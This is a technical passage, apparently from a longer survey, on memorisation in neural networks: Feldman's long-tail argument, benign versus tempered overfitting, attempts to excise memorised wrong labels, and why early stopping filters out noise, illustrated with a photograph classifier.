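The 50 wrong labels make the nearest-neighbour classifier wrong on about 5% of new photographs, so each one adds about 1/1,000 to the error rate on average. Memorising one example of a kind that makes up 1/1,000 of the population lowers the error rate by about the same amount. Whether memorising everything lowers the error rate overall therefore depends on how many useful examples are the only one of their kind, how many wrong labels are in groups with many similar examples, and how widely each wrong label affects the network's predictions. Feldman thinks memorising helps on most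 benchmark datasets, since they have few wrong labels and most of those are on unusual examples.

In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) distinguish rare classes, unusual but valid members of a class, and errors, and they complain that existing theory treats the last two as one group. Feldman's argument is why a learner that has only the sample finds these two hard to tell apart. But a person looking at the hairless cat can usually see that it is a cat, so someone checking the high-scoring photographs by hand can keep the unusual ones and correct the wrong labels.

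### Tests on image datasets

Feldman and Zhang found that removing memorised examples from the ImageNet training set lowered test accuracy more than removing randomly chosen ones. Training without the 32% of examples that had memorisation estimates of 0.3 or more lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while leaving out the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised group included outliers and wrong labels, so its useful examples must have more than made up for them. This is only indirect evidence about memorisation, because removing an example also removes whatever it contributed to shared patterns, whereas a network that merely failed to memorise its label could still learn those patterns from it.

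In their second test, Feldman and Zhang looked for the mechanism. As with the memorisation score, they defined the influence of a training example on a test example as the probability of predicting the test label correctly when the training example is included, minus the probability when it is left out. They then listed pairs from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation estimate of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test example.

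| Dataset | Pairs | Different test images | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the long-tail argument predicts. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang retrained without the training images that the affected test images depended on, which made up at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Memorising the removed images had therefore helped almost entirely with the test images that depended on them.

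The benefit on fresh photographs is probably smaller. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang also chose the training images by their effect on the same test set they used to measure the loss. Still, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked very similar but did not come from the same set of photographs.

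Becker and colleagues discouraged memorisation during training by adding a penalty whenever their extra layer could predict its random labels from the network's features. On ImageNet, the best setting raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, the same penalty lowered test accuracy for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, so the dataset seems to matter more than the architecture.

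Becker and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how well the data cover each class. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, and CIFAR-100 has 500. Their other experiments fit this explanation. The penalty stopped helping when they trained on small subsets of ImageNet, and the network could no longer predict the rare classes on a long-tailed version of ImageNet. The penalty helped substantially when they added wrong labels to the full dataset.

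### Combining memorised examples

In Feldman's account, a memorised example helps with new examples that resemble it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) show in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorised examples can also help in combination, for data in which each label is a sum of contributions from a few features.

Suppose a training example has two common features, worth 2 and 3, and one rare feature, and its label is 9. The learner knows the common values from other examples, so the rare feature must be worth 4. From another example, the learner works out that a different rare feature is worth 7. It can then predict that the two rare features together add 11 to a new example's label, although no training example contained both. The method works when few training examples contain more than one rare feature, and Zhou and colleagues proved that this holds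 if the frequencies fall off fast enough. With noisy labels, the squared error grows in proportion to the noise variance and the number of rare features in the new example, up to a logarithmic factor.

They also tested neural networks. Each input consisted of three images, mostly handwritten digits, and the label was the sum of their values. Ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, had values from 0 to 9, and each appeared in only one training example. Each test input contained two of these characters.

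| Network | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a separate prediction for each image | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on separate features for each image | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network on separate features for each image | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the three images from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, all four networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. Strong weight decay raised the training loss only slightly, to between 0.02 and 0.05, but made the test loss of the first three networks several times higher. The fourth network also memorised its training data but did badly on the new combinations with or without weight decay, so memorisation helped only when the architecture kept the images separate.

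The test reused the same ten character images, so it measured whether a network could recombine them, not whether it could recognise new drawings of them. Strong weight decay also affects more than memorisation. Zhou and colleagues note that memorising can hurt combinations too, such as when a rare example has the wrong label. The mistake would then enter every sum that includes that example.

### Benign overfitting in linear regression

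The long-tail argument explains why fitting unusual labels can help a model generalise, but not why fitting wrong labels often does so little harm. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) identifies when a linear regression model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible.

A linear model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. With more features than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Bartlett and colleagues study the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent finds the same solution if it starts with all weights at zero. If $X$ has one row per training example and $y$ lists the labels, the weights are

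$$\hat\theta = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y.$$

An invented example shows how this solution can fit noise without doing much harm. Each of the 1,000 training examples has 10 strong features, with variance 1, and 100,000 weak features, each set to +0.01 or −0.01 at random. The true values depend only on the strong features, and the labels contain noise with variance 1.

1. The weak features of each example work like a fingerprint. Its squared length is $100{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 10$.
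2. To fit noise of +1 on one example, the solution adds a tenth of that example's fingerprint to the weights. The prediction for that example rises by $10/10 = 1$.
3. A new example has a different fingerprint. Multiplying the two fingerprints feature by feature and adding up the products typically gives about ±0.03, not 10, so the new prediction moves by only about 0.003.
4. The solution does this for all 1,000 examples. The shifts have random signs and largely cancel, so together they move a new prediction by about $\sqrt{1{,}000} \times 0.003$, or 0.1. The squared error is 0.01, which is 1% of the noise variance.

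Estimating the 10 strong weights from 1,000 noisy examples adds another $10/1{,}000$, or 1%, of the noise variance to the expected squared error, as in ordinary regression. Fitting every noisy label exactly therefore adds only about 2% of the noise variance in total.

The solution still uses the strong features for the real pattern, because a strong feature needs a much smaller weight to change the prediction by the same amount. The weak features fit a little of the pattern, so the strong weights are about $1{,}000/(1{,}000+10)$, or 99%, of their proper size. If the weak features were ±0.1, the squared length of a fingerprint would be 1,000, and the strong weights would be only half their proper size.

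For the general result, let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the data along its main directions. Write $s_k = \lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots$ for the total variance left after the top $k$ directions. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for those remaining directions:

$$r_k = \frac{s_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{s_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots}.$$

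Both measure how many directions share the remaining variance. If the remaining variances are all equal, both simply count the directions, which gives 100,000 in the example. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a fixed multiple of $n$. As long as $k^*$ is small compared with $n$, the cost of fitting noise with variance $\sigma^2$ is, up to constant factors,

$$\sigma^2 \left( \frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}} \right).$$

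In the example this is $10/1{,}000 + 1{,}000/100{,}000$, the same 2%. With 2,000 weak features instead of 100,000, the second term alone would be 50%. The true figure would be even higher, because the fingerprints would overlap enough to interfere with one another. So the model needs many more weak directions than training examples, and far more parameters than it needs just to fit the data.

The result also depends on which solution training finds. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, analyse solutions that minimise different measures of the weights' size. For the sum of squares, they require the total variance of the weak features to be far below $n$, and $n$ to be far below the number of weak features. In the example, these three quantities are 10, 1,000 and 100,000, so the condition holds. In some settings, the optimiser Adam tends towards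 the solution whose largest weight is smallest. The first quantity then becomes $(0.01 \times 100{,}000)^2$, or 1,000,000, which is far above $n$, so the guarantee no longer applies. If training minimises the sum of absolute weights, overfitting can fail to be benign even for well-behaved data, with an excess error that grows with the size of the dataset.

These results are only a guide to deep networks. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models in some regimes, but Bartlett and colleagues point out that their theorem's assumptions do not hold even in those regimes.

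### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Fitting noise usually increases test error more in real networks than in the linear example. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by what happens to their test error as the training set grows without limit and the share of wrong labels stays the same.

| Type | Test error in the limit | Example |
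|---|---|---|
| Benign | The best possible | Linear regression with enough weak directions |
| Tempered | Worse than the best possible, better than guessing | Nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | No better than guessing, or unbounded in regression | Regression with a Gaussian kernel and no regularisation |

A single method can produce all three. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, study a classifier in which every training example votes for its own label with weight $1/\text{distance}^\beta$. It always reproduces the training labels, because the weight becomes infinite at distance zero. In $d$ dimensions, the $i$-th nearest example has a weight roughly proportional to $i^{-\beta/d}$, so the ratio of $\beta$ to $d$ decides which neighbours matter:

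- With $\beta = 2d$, the weights are about 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. All the weights after the first add up to 0.64, so the nearest example wins even if its label is wrong. Each wrong label spoils the region around it but nothing further away, and the overfitting is tempered.
- With $\beta = d$, the weights are about 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The second, third and fourth neighbours can together outvote a mislabelled nearest one. With enough data, wrong labels affect only vanishingly small regions, and the overfitting is benign.
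- With $\beta$ below $d$, the weights fall so slowly that distant examples dominate. The classifier can miss the pattern even when almost every label is right. Barzilai and colleagues call this catastrophic because, for some patterns, the error stays above a fixed level however little noise there is.

Only one exact value of $\beta$ gives benign overfitting. The same is true to some extent of kernel regression, which closely matches very wide networks. Mallinar and colleagues found that if the variances along the main directions fall as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the test error of the interpolating solution tends to $\alpha\sigma^2$, where the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is the lowest possible error. For the Laplace kernel in $d$ dimensions, $\alpha$ is $(d+1)/d$, so the excess error is $\sigma^2/d$, or 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions. Their derivation relies on an approximation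 from statistical physics, but simulations agreed with it closely.

Networks trained to fit every label also look tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained residual networks, a common type of image network, to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. More data did not bring the error down to the best possible level. In their classification experiments, each additional 10% of training labels flipped added about 10 percentage points of error. Networks stopped early came much closer to benign. *Deep lifts* (2026) offers some theoretical support. For regression with a fixed share of corrupted labels, it gives an upper bound on the error of interpolating networks that levels off at a value proportional to that share. The bound is consistent with the experiments, but an upper bound cannot show that the error stays that high.

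The photograph network, whose error rises from 8% to 11% as it memorises the wrong labels, fits the same description. A single dataset cannot establish which type of overfitting this is, because the types are defined by what happens as the dataset grows. The network's owner could get a rough indication by flipping some more labels, training on half the photographs and then on all of them, and checking whether the damage shrinks.

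### Why fit the noise at all?

Benign overfitting shows that fitting noise can be harmless, but it gives no reason to do it. Feldman objects that in the settings where theorists have proved interpolation harmless, methods that do not interpolate do as well or better. In the linear example, if we dropped the 100,000 weak features, the only added error would be the 1% from estimating the strong weights, which is half of what fitting everything adds.

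One proposed reason for fitting all the training data is speed, since in some simpler problems gradient descent converges faster when a single solution fits every example. Feldman finds little evidence for this in neural networks, where fitting every example does not seem to affect training speed much. Nearest-neighbour methods and boosting (which combines many simple classifiers) also tend to fit all their training data, though neither relies on this kind of training.

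The long-tail argument gives a better reason. On data with many rare kinds and few wrong labels, tuning a network for accuracy will produce one that memorises aggressively. This does not make fitting every label the best strategy, because a network that fits all 1,000 photographs memorises both the hairless cat and the ordinary cat labelled "dog", and the argument supports memorising only the hairless cat.

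## Attempts to remove memorisation without losing accuracy

The owner of the photograph network might hope to train it fully and then remove the harmful memorised labels, or to confine them during training to a part of the network that is easy to delete. There are two separate obstacles.

One obstacle to removing memorisation without losing accuracy is that a useful rare example and a useless one can look the same in the training data, as the long-tail argument shows. A tool that removed every memorised label would also remove useful ones, such as the label on a hairless cat, so the network could lose accuracy even if the tool worked perfectly. The other obstacle is that the same parameters may hold both the general pattern and the memorised labels. Removing a label may then damage other predictions, even when someone knows exactly which label to remove.

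Most research on removing memorisation addresses the mechanical obstacle. Researchers usually avoid the statistical obstacle by adding noise to the training data themselves, so they know from the start which examples the network had to memorise.

### Regularisation

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary regularisation does not reliably stop a network from fitting random labels, but it might still hinder memorisation more than it hinders ordinary learning. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, using a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They trained separate networks on the true labels and on random ones, with many strengths of six regularisers: dropout, dropout on the inputs, random noise on the inputs, random noise on the hidden units, weight decay, and dropout combined with adversarial training, which adds images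 altered very slightly to change the network's prediction. The ideal regulariser would lower training accuracy on the random labels without changing validation accuracy on the real data.

Dropout came closest to removing memorisation without losing accuracy, especially when combined with adversarial training. Arpit and colleagues concluded that regularisation can substantially slow the memorisation of noise with little effect on learning from real data.

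Feldman and Zhang reply that this does not show that memorisation is unnecessary. They read the experiment as equating memorisation with fitting the whole randomly labelled dataset. The regularised networks still memorised a significant fraction of the random labels and fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, so they could have memorised every unusual photograph in the real data.

The design also leaves out the practitioner's main difficulty, because each network was trained on either true labels or random ones. The photograph network has to avoid fitting the wrong "dog" label while still fitting the hairless cat's label in the same run, and dropout has no information about which label is wrong. Feldman and Zhang expect any technique that limits memorisation to reduce accuracy most on under-represented groups. Other researchers had already seen this with differential privacy, a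 family of training methods that formally limit how much a model can memorise. In the running example, accuracy would probably fall on hairless cats before it fell on ordinary ones.

### Looking for memorisation in the last layers

If a network stored its memorised labels in the last layer or two, one could replace those layers and keep the rest. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, found a setting where this nearly works. Like Zhang and colleagues, they trained a residual network on random labels, but they added data augmentation, showing the network a newly altered copy of each image every time. They cropped, flipped and recoloured the images and blended pairs of them. On top of the main network, called the encoder, they put a projector, a small network with one hidden layer.

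After training, they set the projector aside and classified new images by comparing the encoder's features with those of the training images. Each new image got the most common *true* label among its 20 nearest neighbours. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| How they trained the network | Accuracy using the encoder's features |
|---|---|
| Not at all (random starting parameters) | 40.6% |
| Random labels, no augmentation | 12.4% |
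| Random labels, augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels, no augmentation | 83.6% |
| True labels, augmentation | 91.3% |

When a network was trained to fit random labels without augmentation, its features became worse than an untrained network's. With augmentation, the network still fitted every random label on the original images, but its features became useful. The random labels were easy to recover from the projector but hard to recover from the encoder, so the memorisation was almost entirely in the projector.

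Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. The altered copies add so many training examples that the network can no longer memorise each one separately. It therefore has to give all copies of an image similar features, which also tend to group images of the same class.

In a further test on 1,000 images, they replaced the altered copies of each image with up to 50 different photographs of the same class, all given the original image's random label. Accuracy fell to 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation with altered copies of the same 1,000 images.

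This is far from being a method for removing memorisation. Training made no visible progress for about 3,000 epochs before it suddenly began to work. More importantly, the nearest-neighbour step used the true labels of all the training images, and anyone who had those labels could train on them directly.

Feldman and Zhang reached the opposite conclusion about where memorisation happens. When they tried retraining only the last layer as a shortcut, they missed nearly all the memorised examples in CIFAR-100, even though that layer had ample capacity, with more than 200,000 parameters. The lower layers had already given each memorised image a representation close to those of other images in its class, so the last layer had nothing unusual to learn. Replacing the last layer would therefore have removed almost none of the memorisation.

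The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Anagnostidis and colleagues used entirely random labels, with strong augmentation and a projector with a hidden layer. Feldman and Zhang used the dataset's own labels, most of them right, and a single linear layer. Mostly correct labels give the lower layers a real class to move an odd image towards, which entirely random labels don't. Whatever the reason, a practitioner can't assume that memorisation is in the last layer.

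### Confining memorisation to chosen neurons

Another idea is to decide in advance where in the network memorisation should happen. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried this with language models in *Memorization Sinks*. Memorisation there means reproducing passages repeated in training rather than fitting labels, but the problem of shared parameters is similar.

They first tried to remove memorisation after ordinary training. They trained a model on 20,000 short stories shown once each and another 100 stories shown 128 times each. In a second version, each repeated story came with a string of random tokens (words or word fragments). They used two existing methods to find the neurons most responsible for the repeated text and switched those neurons off. Removing ordinary stories damaged the model's general ability more than removing random strings did. One method removed the random strings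 very effectively but did not work well on the ordinary stories.

Ghosal and colleagues think the model memorises ordinary text partly with the mechanisms it uses for language in general. They proved, for a simplified linear model, that gradient descent does not converge to a solution that separates the two. They note that the random strings are more like label noise than ordinary text is, so wrong labels may be easier to remove than memorised prose.

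Next they tried to force a separation with gradient masking. They divided the neurons in each layer into two groups, then let the repeated stories update only the "memorisation" neurons and everything else update only the "general" ones. This failed in two ways:

- The model predicted new text worse than an ordinary model did, even with all its neurons in place. The general neurons had lost whatever the repeated stories could have taught them.
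- Switching off the memorisation neurons made predictions worse still, and the damage grew as training went on. The general neurons had trained with the memorisation neurons active and had come to depend on their output.

The memorisation sinks method lets every passage update most of the neurons. In a small model, all passages shared 70% of the neurons in the relevant layers, and the other 30% formed a pool of sinks. Each passage had an identification number that determined which 30% of the pool was switched on, so the same sinks came on whenever the passage returned. After training, the researchers switched off all the sinks.

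The method relies on forgetting in the shared neurons, where training on other passages partly overwrites what the model has memorised about one passage before it sees that passage again. A passage's sinks are active less often, so they retain more of it. Once the sinks have stored the passage, its loss stays low and training on it changes the shared neurons less. Different sinks are active at different times during training, so the shared neurons do not come to depend on any of them.

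In the small model, switching off the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about two thirds of its level in a model that had not memorised them. The model still predicted new stories about as well as one trained in the ordinary way. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mixed text. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated passages and the loss on new ones. The models did at least as well as models trained with the repeats removed, so they had kept the general benefit of seeing those stories more than once.

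Memorisation sinks depend on recognising a passage each time it recurs in training. They still worked when 10% of the identification numbers for repeated passages were wrong, but were much less effective at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues tested them only on text. Recognising repeated photographs would be easy, because each could keep the same number from epoch to epoch. But the sinks would then store the hairless cat's correct label along with the wrong labels, and switching the sinks off would remove both. The method therefore partly solves the mechanical problem of isolating memorisation, but not the statistical problem of distinguishing rare, correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones.

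### Memorised answers built on general computation

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined why memorisation is so hard to remove. They trained small transformers on two artificial tasks and gave 5% of the training examples wrong answers. One task was adding four-digit numbers, and the other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires combining two facts (Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen). The models memorised the wrong answers and still got nearly all new questions right.

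Du and colleagues read predictions from a model's intermediate layers as it handled corrupted sums. They found that the model often worked towards the correct answer and then replaced it with the memorised one, rather than skipping the addition and looking up the stored answer. At one layer, they could read the first digit of the correct sum in about half of the corrupted examples and the memorised digit in about 10%. One layer later, they could read the correct digit in about 0% and the memorised digit in about 100%.

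They traced the circuits the model used on the two-fact questions, where a circuit is the smallest set of components and connections that accounts for nearly all of a behaviour. The circuit for answering new questions appeared to lie inside the circuit for recalling memorised wrong answers. They then erased the intermediate name, Drew in the example, from the model's internal state. The model could in principle recall a memorised answer without that name, by going straight from the question to the stored reply. Erasing the name still made the memorised answers much less likely, but it hurt the answers to new questions more.

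Memorisation made only small changes to the addition model and did not create a separate store of wrong answers that could be deleted. For example, the model memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of the correct 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this error had an activation of 2.07 on this sum before memorisation and 0.18 afterwards. Its behaviour on other sums stayed broadly the same, except for similar changes on other corrupted examples.

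Du and colleagues found one intervention that worked. They took a checkpoint from before the model had memorised the wrong answers and copied its activations into the finished model, layer by layer. Memorisation fell sharply, and accuracy on new sums was 100%. But anyone who has such a checkpoint can use it directly, so the method amounts to early stopping with an extra step.

### Splitting a trained network

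The general solution may still be recoverable from a trained network if someone knows what to look for. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. They used half of the 12,769 possible sums for training and assigned wrong answers to up to 80% of that half.

This task has a known solution built from waves. Each hidden neuron has one list of weights for the first number $a$, one for the second number $b$ and one for the answer $c$. In the known solution, each list is a cosine wave with the same frequency $\omega$. If the neuron squares its input, its output includes the term

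$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi\omega(a + b - c)}{113}\right).$$

The term is largest when $c$ equals $a + b$ modulo 113. The unwanted terms depend on where each neuron's waves start, so they can cancel across many neurons, and the correct answer gets the highest score.

Liu and Lu used a more common type of neuron, for which nobody has an exact solution, and guessed that it would learn something similar. They broke each neuron's weights into waves and kept only the strongest frequency. Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, this filtered network was almost perfect on new sums, so the original network had learned the rule, but the memorised answers were interfering with its output. The discarded frequencies kept most of the ability to reproduce the wrong labels but were little use on new sums.

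The filter works only because the researchers knew that the solution consists of waves, and no one has a comparable formula for recognising cats in images. Liu and Lu therefore also tried a method that needs no such knowledge. They ranked the neurons by the largest effect each could have on the output and kept only the top ones, choosing the number that gave the best accuracy on clean validation data. To find the memorising neurons, they started with the lowest-ranked and added more until the selected neurons reproduced the planted wrong labels. Keeping only the top neurons helped, especially when few labels were wrong, but far less than the frequency filter did. The rule was spread across the whole network, and individual neurons carried parts of both the rule and the noise.

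Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, looked for directions that cut across individual parameters. Fisher information measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to a small change in its parameters. For a whole dataset it is an average over the examples,

$$F = \frac{F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_n}{n}.$$

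A direction has a large value in the average if a change along it affects the predictions for most examples. If the change affects the prediction for only one example, dividing by $n$ makes the value tiny. Keeping only the directions with large values should therefore preserve shared patterns and discard memorised details.

Bernstein and colleagues tried this on a residual network trained to fit every label in CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to the training set. When they kept only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer, the network classified real images about as well as before but gave only about 30% of the noise images their assigned labels. In the last layer, accuracy on real and noise images rose together as they kept more directions, with no separation between the two.

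In the other experiment, 10% of the real images had wrong labels. Keeping the top directions weakened the memorised labels in some layers, and the network went back to predicting the true class for some of the mislabelled images. The method separated the two kinds of information even when applied to all the layers together, provided the calculation used only correctly labelled examples. When it used a sample of the full training set, including wrong labels, there was some separation only in individual layers. A practitioner with a reliable list of correctly labelled photographs wouldn't need the method, because they could train on those photographs alone.

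Bernstein and colleagues also solved a linear version exactly. Each of $n$ examples has $r$ informative features and $d$ "barcode" features, random numbers with variance 1 that help to identify the example but have no connection with the true label. If the label noise has total variance $\sigma^2$, deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new data by

$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{d}{n - r - d - 1}.$$

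With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 500 barcode features, the reduction in error is 500/489 (about 1.02) times the noise variance. The formula applies only when there are fewer features than examples, so it does not cover the over-parameterised linear example in the previous section, where fitting the noise was nearly harmless.

In a real network nobody knows which features are barcodes, so the method has to find them by their low variance. In the linear model, an informative feature gets mixed up with the barcodes if its variance is below $1 + \sqrt{d/(n-r)}$, which is about 1.7 here, so discarding the low-variance directions also removes real information. Keeping every direction gives the lowest error when few labels are wrong, but it is better to discard some when more are wrong. Rare examples pose a similar problem, since a weak but real feature can look like noise in a limited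 sample.

Their last experiment allows a direct comparison with early stopping. Small transformers had to infer a linear rule from a few examples in their input. The models first improved on new rules, then got worse as they memorised the limited set of rules used in training. Keeping only the top directions in one layer of the finished model closed about half of the gap between it and the best early-stopped model.

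### Probes on networks trained with shuffled labels

Liu and Lu's filtered network shows that a network can contain a better solution than its predictions reflect. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the same effect in image networks, but gave their method no true labels. They shuffled some of the labels, trained the networks without regularisation until they fitted nearly all the training labels (or for 500 epochs), and then attached a probe, a simple classifier that takes one layer's features as input.

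For each class, the probe takes the layer's outputs for all training images with that label, whether or not the label is correct, and finds the main directions in which those outputs lie. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions are at the smallest angle to the image's output.

The table gives the *relative* improvement of the best layer's probe over the network's test accuracy. A gain of 100% means the probe was right twice as often as the network.

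| Network and dataset | 20% of labels redrawn | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.9% | 31.6% | 75.0% | 159.9% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.5% | 33.5% | 84.9% | 189.0% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 33.6% | 53.1% | 64.9% | 45.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.4% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 119.2% |

On MNIST with 80% of labels redrawn, the network classified 34% of new digits correctly, and the probe more than 80%. The redrawn labels were chosen at random from all ten classes, which helps explain the probe's accuracy. About 28% of the images labelled "3" are threes, and each other digit makes up only about 8%, so the threes can still dominate the main directions. If annotators kept making the same mistake, such as labelling most foxes as dogs, the probe would probably learn it too.

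Ketha and Ramaswamy picked the best layer by its accuracy on the test set, which inflates the probe's gains somewhat. Early stopping also often did as well as the probe. On MNIST, the early-stopped network stayed above 90% accuracy even with 80% of labels redrawn, and the probe came close but didn't match it. On CIFAR-100, however, the probe beat early stopping when fewer than 60% of the labels had been redrawn.

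In a follow-up paper, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) applied the probe throughout training. Its accuracy was already well above chance before training, when the networks' parameters were random. In ResNet-18, the probe's accuracy at its best layers was hardly higher after training than before, so most of that network's gain in the table is little evidence of what it learned in training. In most of the other networks, the probe's accuracy rose early in training along with the network's own. The network's accuracy then fell steeply as it memorised the wrong labels, while the probe's accuracy at the best layers fell less.

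Ketha and Ramaswamy also found a way to restore some of this accuracy to the network. They replaced the original probe with a linear one that uses a single direction per class, and wrote those directions into the weights of the network's final layer. This often raised test accuracy without further training or true labels. ResNet-18 was again the main exception, and the edit lowered its accuracy at low noise levels.

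The owner of the photograph network could, with little effort, test this edit on the 500 hand-checked validation photographs. The gain is likely to be small, because only 5% of the training labels are wrong, and in most of these experiments the probes gained least at the lowest noise level, where 20% of labels were redrawn.

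## Why shared patterns are usually learned before individual labels

The photograph network learns to recognise the animals by epoch 20 and memorises most of the wrong labels only later. Early stopping helps only because learning happens in this order. The order does not follow from the training loss alone, since a wrong label adds to the loss in the same way as a right one. It probably arises because many examples push the parameters towards a shared pattern, while usually only one example pushes them towards fitting a particular wrong label.

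### Experiments with partly random labels

Arpit and colleagues saw networks learn shared patterns before individual labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after replacing 20% to 80% of the training labels with random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks reached high accuracy on the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The peak was lower when more labels were random, so even stopping training at the peak would not have removed the full effect of the noise.

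Arpit and colleagues tested whether some examples are easier to learn than others. If a network stored every example separately, all of them should be about equally hard. They trained a fully connected network for a single epoch, repeated this 100 times with different starting parameters and data orders, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network got many examples right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. When pure noise replaced the images, error rates varied between examples about as much as chance would produce if all were equally hard (a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points over 100 runs). Error rates varied somewhat more for real images with random labels, so the networks were learning some shared patterns even when the labels were random.

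Another measurement tracked how complicated the learned function was. Arpit and colleagues call an image $x$ a critical sample if some nearly identical image $\hat{x}$ gets a different predicted class:

$$\text{class}(\hat{x}) \ne \text{class}(x), \qquad |\hat{x}_j - x_j| \le r \ \text{ for every pixel } j.$$

They set $r$ to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change far too small for a person to notice. The critical sample ratio is the share of images that are critical samples. The search for $\hat{x}$ can miss some critical samples, so the measured ratio is a lower bound. A high ratio means the boundaries between predicted classes run close to many images. On CIFAR-10 validation images, the ratio rose during training and then levelled off, and it was higher for networks trained on random labels or random images than for networks trained on real data. With partly random labels, it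 rose sharply as the network moved from fitting the real pattern to fitting the noise.

These experiments show that networks usually learn shared patterns before individual labels, but they don't show why. Arpit and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why networks that can fit noise find solutions that generalise. In linear models, at least, the reason for the order is easy to derive.

### How training time acts as a filter

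Consider a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero and trains on squared error. To simplify the algebra, we assume very small steps, an idealisation called gradient flow, and measure training time $t$ as the step size times the number of steps. The training inputs vary along a set of perpendicular main directions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$ equal to the average squared value of the inputs along it. The model's weight along one direction is $w$, and the weight that best fits the training labels is $\hat{w}$.

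1. The gradient for $w$ is an average over all the training examples of the prediction error times the input's value along this direction.
2. The inputs' values along different main directions are uncorrelated, so errors from the other directions average out. What remains is $\lambda$ times the gap between $\hat{w}$ and $w$.
3. The weight therefore changes at the rate $dw/dt = \lambda(\hat{w} - w)$. Starting from zero, this gives

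$$w(t) = (1 - e^{-\lambda t})\,\hat{w}.$$

By time $t$ the model has fitted a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of each direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, so it learns directions with large eigenvalues first. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives the same solution for any set of features.

In the linear example of benign overfitting, the 10 strong features have eigenvalues of about 1. Each example's fingerprint of weak features has a squared length of 10, and the other 999 examples have values close to zero in that direction, so its eigenvalue is about 10/1,000, or 0.01.

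| Training time $t$ | Fraction fitted, shared pattern ($\lambda = 1$) | Fraction fitted, noise direction ($\lambda = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 39.3% |
| 500 | 100.0% | 99.3% |

With a step size of 0.1, $t = 5$ is 50 steps and $t = 500$ is 5,000. If training stops between them, the model has fitted nearly the whole pattern but only part of the noise.

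The filter depends on how many examples share a direction, regardless of whether their labels are correct. The hairless cat is labelled correctly, but few other photographs support that label, so the network learns it late, at about the same time as the wrong labels. Early stopping therefore prevents some of the useful memorisation described in Feldman's long-tail argument. If the annotators had labelled every long-haired cat "dog", the network would learn that mistake early because many examples would share it.

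In this example, 1% of the random noise lies in the strong directions. The model fits this noise as fast as it fits the pattern, so no stopping time can remove it.

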